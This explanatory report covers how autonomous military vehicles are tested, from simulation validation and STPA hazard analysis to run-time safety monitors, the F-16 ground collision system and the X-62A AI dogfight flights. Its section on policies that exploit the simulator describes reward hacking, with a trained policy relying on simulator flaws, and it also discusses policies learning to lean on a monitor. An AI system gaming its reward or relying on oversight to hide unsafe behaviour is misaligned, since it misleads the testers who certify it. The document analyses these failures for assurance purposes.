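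*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative AI that turns random noise into realistic data, here vehicle paths. The model steers one hostile car while a separate planning program drives the car under test. A scoring formula guides the hostile car towards dangerous behaviour. The two cars react to each other, so the danger develops during the run instead of following a script. Other vehicles follow a standard traffic model, while pedestrians and other road users repeat recorded movements and can't react to the cars. A naval version would also need realistic records of how vessels move, and harbour records may include few hostile vessels.

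### Mixing real and simulated vessels

Testing with only simulated vessels can't show how the real boat handles in waves. Live, virtual and constructive testing adds real equipment and people:

- live elements are real, such as the patrol boat at sea
- virtual elements are simulated vessels or equipment with real people at the controls, such as a ferry steered by a captain in a simulator
- constructive elements are entirely simulated, such as a dozen yachts under a program's control

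In a test that combines real and simulated vessels, an autonomous boat might patrol an empty stretch of water while a computer adds a simulated freighter to its radar data. The boat's real rudder and engines respond to the freighter, but a wrong turn doesn't cause a collision. A person steers the freighter, so it may behave in ways that no programmer thought of.

The guidebook advises testers to begin with mostly constructive elements and replace them with virtual and live ones as the system matures. Between these stages, they can run the boat's software on its onboard computer, connected to a real-time simulator, to check whether the software responds fast enough on that hardware. A steering policy that works well on a powerful office computer may respond several seconds late on a small processor that is also running the vessel classifier.

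With Pentagon funding, engineers at Johns Hopkins developed Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, a system of this kind for uncrewed aircraft. According to a presentation by Johns Hopkins APL (2018), people often asked its engineers to prove that their autonomy software had no fatal flaw. This led them to rethink how to test autonomous systems in general.

Combining live and simulated elements creates technical problems. If the boat's position reaches the simulation two seconds late, the simulated freighter will respond to where the boat used to be. According to the guidebook, two common simulation platforms, Unity and Unreal Engine, handle rotations differently, which makes it harder to connect them to live systems. Adding the freighter directly to the radar data bypasses the antenna and leaves out the sea clutter around a real echo, so it tests the boat's decisions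 better than its ability to detect ships.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

Before testers rely on a simulation, they verify that its program does what the designers intended and validate it against the real world. A responsible official then accredits it, formally accepting it for a stated use. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 covers all three steps.

The stated use matters because no simulation is accurate for everything. A model of the patrol boat might predict its turning circle within five metres in calm water but be unable to predict how it rolls in a two-metre sea. An official could accredit the model for testing collision avoidance in calm water but not in rough weather. If the developers later changed the hull or added a gun, the testers would have to check whether the model still matched the boat.

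To validate a simulation, testers run the same scenarios in it and at sea. The guidebook tells them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the boat's closest approach averages 600 metres both in simulation and at sea, but the standard deviation is 20 metres in simulation and 60 at sea. If both sets of results follow a normal distribution, the simulated boat would come within 500 metres of another vessel less than once in a million encounters, while the real boat would do so about once in 21, a difference testers would miss if they compared only the averages.

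The comparison also has to include difficult conditions. A simulation that matches reality when the boat passes one slow ferry on a clear day may not match it when five vessels converge in rain. Live trials near the boundaries found by a search can test both the boat and the simulation. The simulation's builders will adjust it to fit the live results they have seen, so testers should hold back some results to check it afterwards.

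The guidebook recommends alternating between large batches of cheap simulations and small numbers of more accurate, expensive tests. The simulations cover many conditions and show where the accurate tests will be most informative. If the two disagree, the simulation is usually flawed, and testers should correct it and repeat the earlier runs, since the flaw undermines those results too. Testers on a programme that is already late will be tempted to skip the repeats.

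The guidebook also recommends that the government own the simulation, to keep it independent of the developer's goals, and that the simulation run the vehicle's actual software. Both are easier to arrange before the government signs the contract, as is access to the developer's data.

### Policies that exploit the simulator

Accreditation matters even more for a policy trained in simulation, because an error in the simulator can give the policy an easy way to earn points. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) uses the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns points in a way the designer didn't intend, often without achieving the goal.

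Suppose a programmer writes the simulated freighters so that they always slow down when another vessel comes close. A policy that cuts across their bows saves time and never causes a collision in the simulation, so training reinforces it. The policy learns to rely on freighters slowing down in time, but real ones can't, because a loaded freighter at sea may need well over a kilometre to stop.

If the developers test the policy in the same simulator, the freighters will slow down there too. The policy might complete 29,956 simulated missions without a collision, enough under the zero-failure formula to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of a collision per mission. That limit would be correct for the simulator, but the navy could learn almost nothing from it about the risk in the harbour. Running more tests would only make the misleading result look more certain. Adaptive stress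 testing wouldn't help, because its adversary can choose only from the behaviour the simulator allows, and the simulated freighters always slow down.

Engineers who write rules can also draw wrong conclusions from a simulator, particularly if they adjust the rules until the simulated boat performs well. But they have far fewer numbers to adjust, and a reviewer can read the finished rules. Any sailor would see the mistake in a rule that made the boat cross a freighter's bow at close range.

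Even in an error-free simulator, a policy can learn to rely on the wrong feature, like the vehicle that stopped for anything of a particular red. Ellis and colleagues describe a program that appears to have learned to travel to a goal square on a grid but, because of how its training environment was set up, has learned to travel to a green one. The patrol boat's policy might learn to follow a line of buoys that happened to mark the safe route in every simulated harbour.

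One remedy is to test the policy in a simulator built by a different team. This helps only where the two teams made different mistakes, and they may share some if they used the same charts or the same published model of ship movement. Another is automatic domain randomisation, in which a program varies details of the simulation, such as the lighting, the sensor noise or how quickly freighters slow down. The guidebook recommends it for testing as well as training, because it can produce conditions that a human planner would overlook. People still choose what to vary and how far. If nobody includes a freighter that doesn't slow down at all, the policy can still rely on freighters slowing down. Testers also need to use different ranges from those used in training, or the test conditions will again resemble the training conditions.

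Testers eventually have to compare the simulation with the real vehicle. Simulation was central to developing the learned software flown on the Air Force's X-62A, but engineers found differences between simulated and real flight when they moved the software to the aircraft.

### What coverage can show

Like other deliberately difficult tests, searches can find failures without showing how often they will happen. The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, but this isn't an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. The search also gives each failure a likelihood score, but the scores only rank failures and aren't probabilities. Lee and colleagues also report that, in a separate set of about 75 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had near-collisions at a rate of about 3.6 in 10,000.

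Testers can sometimes estimate the failure rate in service from their scenarios if they know how often each test condition occurs there. Suppose an autonomous boat will operate in a harbour that has fog on 5 per cent of nights, but half of its 1,000 test runs take place in fog. The boat fails in 20 of the 500 foggy runs and one of the 500 clear ones, a raw failure rate of 2.1 per cent. Weighting each result by how common the conditions are gives (0.05 × 4%) + (0.95 × 0.2%) = 0.39 per cent. This works if the runs are otherwise typical of foggy and clear nights, but not if a search program picked the worst encounters within each group or if an enemy decides when the difficult conditions will occur.

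The guidebook argues for searches because an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, and testers with little money need to know where to look. A test that the boat will obviously pass or fail wastes a day at sea. The guidebook doesn't present searches as a way to measure failure rates. Its argument is strong support for using searches to plan live trials, but much weaker support for fielding the boat, because a search may stop finding failures when it no longer generates useful scenarios, even if the boat still has faults.

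The guidebook's claims for simulation are less careful. It states that simulation "ensures comprehensive testing" by addressing all operational conditions and edge cases. Elsewhere, it says that the number of possible interactions with the world is unmanageably large, which "effectively prohibits comprehensive system testing". The second statement is more convincing. Even if each encounter took one second to simulate, 10,000 processors would need more than three years to run a trillion of them, and the developers might retrain the policy many times in that period. Simulation could still cover a large share of the combinations on a short list, such as the 65,536 for the patrol boat, but that share depends entirely on what people put on the list.

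The remaining objection is that scenarios come from human imagination. According to the guidebook, automated methods produce scenarios people would have overlooked, and the searches partly support this. A program can combine fog, a trawler and a lost radio link in a way no planner considered, but it can't add a factor that nobody gave it. If the list omits a sailing regatta, a tow rope between two barges or a crew that deliberately blocks the channel, that factor won't appear in any run.

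Testers can reduce this problem by asking fishermen, pilots and harbour masters what goes wrong, by studying accident reports, and by adding to the list whenever the boat does something unexpected at sea. They should also publish the factors they left out or held constant along with the coverage figure, because an official who reads that the tests covered every pair of conditions may not realise that the tide, for example, never changed.

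## Hazard analysis and run-time limits on behaviour

Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find dangers that a planner's list of test factors might omit, such as a tow rope between two barges. Engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent and work backwards to possible causes, ideally before the boat is built. The findings also help them decide which limits a simple program should enforce while the boat is under way.

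### The military system safety standard

American programmes assess hazards under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). The current revision is dated 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). In 2024 a Pentagon working group identified 62 gaps in the standard, and its findings may lead to a new edition.

Engineers list the hazards, assess and reduce the risk of each, and check that the reduction worked. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme tracks it for the life of the system. Each hazard gets a severity category, from negligible to catastrophic, and a probability level. A death or a loss of more than $10 million counts as catastrophic. The table shows the resulting risk for a collision that could kill someone, using the standard's example ranges.

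| Probability level | Example range | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium |

If the navy applies these ranges to each mission, the boat must complete 2,995 missions without a fatal collision to show, by the zero-failure formula, that the likelihood of one is no higher than "remote". Showing that it is "improbable" would take about three million such missions, or some 2,000 years with four prototypes.

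Engineers can estimate how likely a steering pump is to fail from the failure records of thousands of similar pumps. Software has no such history, and the standard states that the probability of software failure is very hard to estimate, so it uses the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment instead. That control and the severity of the possible harm together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

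| Control category | Meaning | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing else can reliably step in to prevent the accident | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to step in | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Something else must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard | Same, without analysis of code |
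| 4. Influential | A person decides, using the software's information | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | The software can't affect safety | None |

The standard's substitute for a probability works for written steering rules, because a reviewer can read the code. It fails for a trained policy, for much the same reason as the probability itself. The policy's behaviour depends on its weights, so a reviewer could check every line of the short program that runs them and learn nothing about whether the boat avoids ferries.

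If a programme doesn't complete the work for the most critical software, the standard rates the risk as high, and the service's top acquisition official has to accept it. That rating correctly reflects the missing work, but it would be the same for a good policy and a bad one. A programme could also review the short program, record the code analysis as complete and get a lower rating that means very little. DSIAC's 2024 webinar on Army safety certification, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications*, warned that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI-enabled systems.

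Some analysts avoid the problem by assuming that the software will fail. In a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, they set the software's probability of failure to 1. The boat's calculated safety then depends only on what else could prevent the collision.

The standard also defines event risk, which is the risk during a test of a specified configuration of hardware and software. A retrained policy is a new configuration, so the team has to reassess the risk before the next trial.

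### Four steps from losses to causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, since an accident can happen when every part works but one of them gives the wrong command for the situation. It doesn't need a failure probability. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out the method in a 2018 handbook. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this four-step method.

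The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the patrol boat, the losses might be an injury or death, damage to a vessel, and an intruder reaching the harbour unreported. One hazard is that the boat comes within 500 metres of another vessel. Because a failed mission counts as a loss, the team can't prevent every loss by keeping the boat in its berth.

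Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The operator ashore can change the boat's route or order it to stop. The steering policy commands the rudder and throttle, using radar tracks and the classifier's labels. The boat sends its position and status to the operator.

In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions by checking four ways each command could cause a hazard. The table shows these checks for the command to turn away from another vessel.

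| Type | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The policy holds its course as a trawler with its nets out approaches from the left |
| Given | The policy turns away from a ferry and towards a yacht |
| Wrong time or order | The policy turns 20 seconds before the closest approach |
| Too long or too short | The policy returns to its route before the freighter has passed |

Finally, the team asks why each of these might happen. The policy might hold its course because the classifier has labelled the trawler an ordinary motor vessel, because the radar has lost it among the waves, or because trawlers always got out of the way in the training simulator. The operator might not step in because the screen reads "collision avoidance on", even though that message may mean only that the program is running, not that it has detected the trawler.

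*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example of an accident that a search for failed components would miss, because nothing breaks. An uncrewed aircraft abandons a landing although it has too little fuel to try again. It was slipping sideways at altitude, and from this its software inferred a strong crosswind at the landing site. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so they expect the aircraft to land and don't order it to.

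### The method in a flight test

Thomas and Bowers, an Air Force flight tester, also used STPA on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that first flew under neural-network control in July 2023. Developers had trained the networks by reinforcement learning in simulation. The analysts assumed that a network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would be adequate.

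The aircraft had command limiters, which kept each of the network's commands between a minimum and a maximum. The team found that the limiters didn't block dangerous combinations of permitted commands. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could rock the aircraft more and more violently while each command stayed within its limits.

Another safeguard switched the network off if the aircraft went outside set limits on speed and altitude. Testers couldn't easily change those limits, so they could test the safeguard only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and "autonomy mode" didn't always mean that the network was in control.

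According to the guidebook, the analysis found 50 safety-critical issues after the aircraft's mandatory safety reviews and led to 49 changes in flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the reviews had missed things, although nobody ran a different method for comparison, and Thomas helped write the STPA handbook. Procedural changes are also the weakest kind of remedy. The system safety standard ranks procedures and training last, below removing a hazard through design, but the aircraft's design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis.

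According to the guidebook, the quality of STPA results varies with the team's skill. STPA also doesn't rank the hazards it finds by probability, so officials need other evidence to decide which ones they can accept.

### Turning an unsafe action into a test

An autonomous boat might hold its course when a trawler approaches from the left. Suppose the boat is heading north at 10 metres per second, and the trawler is 1,500 metres ahead and 300 metres to the left, moving east at 2 metres per second. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 150 seconds. The testers require the boat to start turning at least 90 seconds before the closest approach, which means within the next 60 seconds, and to pass at least 500 metres from the trawler.

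The testers vary the encounter using the causes from the fourth step. They run it once with the correct label and once after forcing the classifier to report an ordinary motor vessel. They then delay the label by a minute, and later cut the radio link as well.

If the boat passes the test with the correct label but fails with the wrong one, its safety in this encounter depends entirely on the classifier. The developers could try to make the classifier better at recognising trawlers, or add a safeguard that does not rely on the classifier's labels.

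### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Run-time assurance is a safeguard of this second kind. The boat keeps its trained policy, which nobody fully trusts, and a separate monitor checks each command before it reaches the rudder and throttle. If the command would take the boat somewhere unsafe, a switch replaces it with a command from a simple backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a compact form of the switching rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

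u = u_policy if φ(x, u_policy) is in S, and u = u_backup otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the controls, x is the boat's current state (its position and speed), and φ predicts its state one step later. S is the safe set, the states from which the backup can still keep the boat within its limits.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states that obey the limits, because some of those states lead unavoidably to a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver or computer can prevent it from doing so.

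For the patrol boat, suppose the limit is 50 metres from a moored barge and the backup puts the engines into reverse. The engines take one second to respond and then slow the boat by 0.5 metres per second every second. The radar's distance can be wrong by 20 metres. At speed v, the backup needs a measured distance of at least

50 + 20 + v + v² / (2 × 0.5)

metres. That is 180 metres at 10 metres per second and 100 metres at 5. The policy can do whatever it likes farther out, but the monitor blocks any command that would break this rule one step later. Other designs don't switch to a backup and instead change the policy's command by the smallest amount that keeps the boat safe.

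Hazard analysis can supply the limits, since STPA produces constraints such as "keep 50 metres from moored vessels". The monitor also lets testers try more aggressive manoeuvres without expecting to lose the boat. Flight limits serve this purpose on the X-62A, where a safety pilot told The Air Current that they helped to keep AI flights "low risk". Testers should still record each intervention as a mistake by the policy, because otherwise an unsafe policy will look safe when the monitor works well.

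### Proving the smaller part

The monitor doesn't depend on how the policy works internally. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again when the policy changes, and verifying it doesn't get harder as the policy becomes more complex. This partly addresses the problem that retraining resets the policy's count of clean missions, because the monitor's count carries over.

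Testing the policy separately from the monitor and backup can take far fewer trials. Suppose the navy wants no more than one collision in 100,000 missions. By the zero-failure formula, showing this directly takes almost 300,000 missions without a collision. If the policy needs rescuing on at most 1 mission in 100, and the monitor and backup fail at most once in 1,000 rescues, the collision rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Testers could support the first figure with 299 missions that needed no rescue, and the second with 2,995 successful rescues, which they can provoke by sending dangerous commands. These totals give somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence in the combined figure.

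The multiplication is valid only if the rescues testers provoke resemble those the policy will need and the monitor doesn't tend to fail when the policy does. If heavy rain hides a barge from the radar, the policy steers at it and the monitor doesn't intervene. Retraining matters too, because a new policy that needed rescuing on 1 mission in 10 would raise the collision rate tenfold, even with the same monitor. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller's safety, not replace it.

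A monitor may also be small enough for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or model meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. For the barge, the proof is short. The monitor passes a command only if the backup will still work one step later. At that next step, the monitor either blocks the new command and uses the backup, which still works, or passes the command after making the same check. A boat that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

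Proving anything similar about the classifier is much harder. A 100-by-100-pixel grey image with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and Ellis and colleagues note that such large numbers of states make formal methods difficult to scale. Engineers also have no specification in pixels to prove the classifier against, so faster provers alone wouldn't be enough.

A proof also applies only to the model of the boat that engineers used. If a full load of fuel halves the boat's deceleration, it needs 210 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the backup starts at 180 metres, the boat will hit the barge at almost 4 metres per second, even though the proof contains no mistake.

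### The F-16's ground collision system

The longest public record of run-time assurance in a military aircraft comes from the F-16 fighter, where the main controller is a human pilot. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only issued warnings, so they could not help an unconscious pilot.

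Its designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, lists in order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger or exceed their limits.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and use weapons without unwanted activations.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system that sometimes took control unnecessarily could cause accidents, and pilots would switch it off. This order means the system won't prevent every crash. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Engineers could reasonably let the monitor on an uncrewed boat intervene earlier, since there is no pilot to disturb.

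*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, describes the test plan. Testers measured danger in seconds, because a height that is ample in a shallow dive may be far too low in a steep one. "Available reaction time" was how much longer the system could have waited before it was too late to recover. The plan was to simulate each run over smooth terrain first, then fly with at least four seconds available. On selected runs that imitated accidents, crews would reduce this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room watched altitude, dive angle, bank and speed, and could call for the pilot to abort. The tests covered dives of up to 90 degrees and upside-down flight.

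To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, pilots flew towards terrain without the system, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers used the results to define a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer object to a recovery and the last moment when one would work. The system has to act within that time. The final test flight, over the Sierra Nevada and Death Valley, checked for unwanted activations at low level, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers to reduce such activations further.

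Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure by the end of testing in 2010. Testers chose the runs and flew many of them one after another, so the recoveries were neither independent nor typical of service. If they had been both, the zero-failure formula would support a failure rate below about 1 in 560.

The record in service is stronger evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest public count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page dates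 its count or reports how often the system took control unnecessarily.

Interviews with 15 test pilots suggested that the lack of false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust it too much, believing it will always save them, and fly more aggressively. A policy trained with a monitor in place could similarly learn to rely on the monitor if its scoring formula didn't penalise interventions.

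The F-16 is a favourable case for run-time limits because the hazard is terrain, which is stationary and involves no deception, and an aircraft near the ground can usually escape by climbing. Engineers had also worked on the technology for more than two decades before these tests. Most pilots rarely need the system, but a poorly trained policy might approach its limits every night.

### What the monitor cannot check

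The patrol boat's monitor must rely on live sensors because it has no map of moving ships. A safe backup is also harder to find at sea. Stopping is a good response to a moored barge, but it could leave the boat directly in front of a ferry. A backup that could choose between stopping, turning and speeding up would handle more situations but would be more complex and harder to verify. The guidebook on autonomous systems calls it a significant challenge to define a boundary of safe behaviour that depends on many factors and to check it in real time.

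Engineers can help by giving the monitor its own computer and, if possible, its own radar, separate from those the policy uses. In July 2026 the Air Force published two standard designs that separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems, according to *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026).

A separate monitor doesn't help with mistaken identity. Suppose the classifier on an armed autonomous patrol boat labels a fishing boat as a fast attack boat. The monitor can confirm that the target is within range, that the gun isn't pointing at a ferry terminal and that the patrol hasn't ended, but a shot that meets all these limits would still hit the wrong vessel. To catch the error, the monitor would need its own classifier to identify the vessel, and proving that classifier reliable would be difficult for the same reasons.

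Run-time monitors can check more than speed and distance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes testing whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. A similar monitor on an autonomous patrol boat could reject a route that left the boat without enough fuel to return. It would not detect that the boat's classifier had mistaken a fishing boat for an attack boat.

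Another safeguard is to have the classifier estimate its own uncertainty, so that the boat can refer doubtful cases to the operator. Ellis and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce, such as unfamiliarity with a type of vessel, from randomness that no amount of data would remove. But these estimates also come from a trained model, which can assign high confidence to a wrong label, particularly if an enemy has designed a paint pattern to cause this. Testers would need to check that about 90 per cent of the labels given with 90 per cent confidence are correct, and repeat the check on unfamiliar vessels.

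The monitor could also compare the label with an independent source, such as the identity signal that many ships broadcast, and block the gun from firing if the two do not match. That would catch some labelling errors, but small boats often carry no transmitter and an enemy can send a false signal.

The boat can sometimes avoid collisions without identifying other vessels. If the monitor treats every vessel as a trawler with its nets out, a wrong label matters much less. However, the boat will then sometimes turn when the collision regulations require it to hold its course, which may confuse the other skipper. The equivalent rule for a gun is to hold fire whenever a target's identity is in doubt, which protects fishing boats but also any attacker who can pass for one.

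## Live trials during development

Simulation, hazard analysis and run-time monitors all depend on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Live trials check those models against a real vehicle, but they put people and prototypes in danger. Testers limit the danger with a build-up approach, adding one risk per flight or voyage, and only after simulation and the previous trial have both gone as expected.

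### One new risk at a time

For the patrol boat, a build-up might look like this:

1. With the boat moored, the team checks the emergency stop and what happens when the radio link drops.
2. On closed water with no other traffic, the boat follows a route at low speed while a crew aboard stands ready to take the controls.
3. A computer adds a simulated freighter to the boat's radar data.
4. A crewed launch crosses ahead on a course that would miss the boat by 300 metres even if the boat never turned. In later runs the team cuts that margin to 200 metres, then 100.
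5. The team repeats the crossings at full speed, then at night, then with more vessels.
6. The crew leaves the boat, and a launch follows it with a separate emergency stop.

Before each run, the team uses simulation to predict the result. Suppose it predicts that the boat will pass 700 metres from the launch, and the boat passes at 620, still well outside the 500-metre limit. If the next run has a predicted distance of 550 metres, the same 80-metre error would bring the boat to 470, inside the limit. The team should find the cause of the error before continuing. If it has changed only one thing since the last run, it will have far fewer possible causes to check.

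The approach assumes that a boat that behaves well at one step will behave similarly at a slightly harder one. This assumption is less reliable for a trained policy, so testers need smaller steps near any boundary that a simulated search has found. Retraining also undermines the build-up, because a different policy completed the earlier steps. Repeating every step at sea after each retraining would take too long for most programmes. A compromise is to repeat every step in simulation and a few at sea, including the hardest step the old policy passed.

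### The X-62A's first flights

The X-62A is the fullest public example of a build-up with learned software. It is a two-seat F-16 modified so that engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base. In December 2022 it carried agents, trained programs that choose the aircraft's manoeuvres, for the Air Combat Evolution programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

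The agents had learned dogfighting, or close-range air combat, through reinforcement learning in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In 2020 one agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight.

The companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for the December flights. The agents flew from varying starting conditions against simulated adversaries and used simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme skipped a planned intermediate phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

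Skipping a step in a build-up is risky, and the risk was tolerable mainly because of the X-62A's safeguards. A safety pilot could disengage the AI by independent means. The aircraft also had "safety trips", a form of run-time assurance that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. A small drone would have put no one aboard at risk, but it would have handled differently from an F-16, so its flights would have been weaker evidence about the full-size aircraft.

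### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. Nobody has published the reason for this order, but the pursuer has more control over the distance between the two aircraft, so the human pilot would have had most of that control in the defensive runs.

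*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which the announcement doesn't specify, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot who waited until then to see whether the agent would turn away would have had almost no time to react. Much of the protection therefore had to come from the design of each run and from how the agents had performed in earlier, easier runs.

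Officials have not released the results of the fights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, declined to give them because they were classified. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but it is unclear whether he meant the live flights or simulated ones. Without the results, outsiders can't tell how much performance the agents gave up for safety. An agent could have flown very safely by keeping well away from its opponent, for example, but it would have been useless in combat.

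### How many flights the record covers

The Air Force reported 21 test flights, with changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over their course. The 21 almost certainly include the dogfights, although Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all of them before the dogfight phase. The Department of Defense dated the flights between December 2022 and September 2023, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports, and Kohler's official account gives 21 as the total for the work that ended in the dogfights.

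More than half of the flights may have taken place in the first weeks. According to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, 12 AI flight tests took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. These were part of a wider campaign that also involved the Air Force Research Laboratory, so DARPA's total may not include all 12. If it does, only nine flights came later, including every dogfight.

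According to the official announcement, safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Hefron told reporters that they had not needed to during the earlier flights either, although they did switch between agents to compare them. Together, the two statements cover the whole programme, but only takeovers by pilots. The official accounts don't give the number of times the automatic safety trips intervened, and an agent that reached a safety limit on every flight could still have a record of no takeovers.

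### What no takeovers can prove

The 21 flights were not identical trials. Engineers retrained the AI every day, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Even if the flights had been identical and independent, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 13 per cent on the true takeover rate at 95 per cent confidence. The table shows how this limit rises when testers count only flights that had more in common.

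| Flights counted | Number | Upper limit on takeover rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight, as if one system flew them all | 21 | 13% |
| Flights after December 2022, if there were nine | 9 | 28% |
| Two flights of one version | 2 | 78% |
| One flight of one version | 1 | 95% |

The lower rows are too pessimistic if most of the software changes were small, and engineers who knew what had changed could argue that some of the earlier flights still counted. But the changes averaged almost 5,000 lines of code per flight, not counting any changes to the networks' weights. Even if the software stayed the same, showing a takeover rate below 1 in 100 would require 299 flights without a takeover. At the programme's pace of 21 flights in ten months, that would take about 12 years.

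Kohler's article describes the flights as proof that the safe use of AI in aerospace is "possible". A few successful flights are enough to support that claim, but not to show that a particular agent is safe enough to fly without its safety pilots. The programme was not designed to produce such an agent. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was a problem that let the school start testing this kind of software in the air.

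### Where flight differed from simulation

DARPA reported no major problems in the first flights but "some differences" from the simulated results. In one example from Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, pilots noticed that the company's agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb for limiting closing speed based on range, and engineers added it to the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but it doesn't publish measurements.

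The correction was simple, but the developers had no experienced pilot in the cockpit to recognise that the approach was unstable. A simulator can calculate the closing speed exactly, but it will not warn that the speed is too high unless someone has set a limit.

Early simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane", as Hefron put it, and the developers added these before the live flights. An F-16 that turns too tightly can exceed the load its structure is built to carry. If a simulated aircraft never breaks, training favours the tightest turn that wins the fight. The agents' simulated victories over human pilots may therefore have depended partly on turns that no real aircraft could have survived.

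The developers found this fault before anyone flew, which counts in favour of the build-up. They also trained and tested the agents against rules on collision avoidance, weapons zones and safe directions of fire. The Department of Defense described this work as coming "in advance of" formal verification methods for AI, meaning that the team relied on tests because it had no proof that the agents would obey the rules.

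### Later work on the X-62A

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. Real sensors matter because an agent's task is much easier with a clean, accurate position for the opponent than with a faint, intermittent infrared signal.

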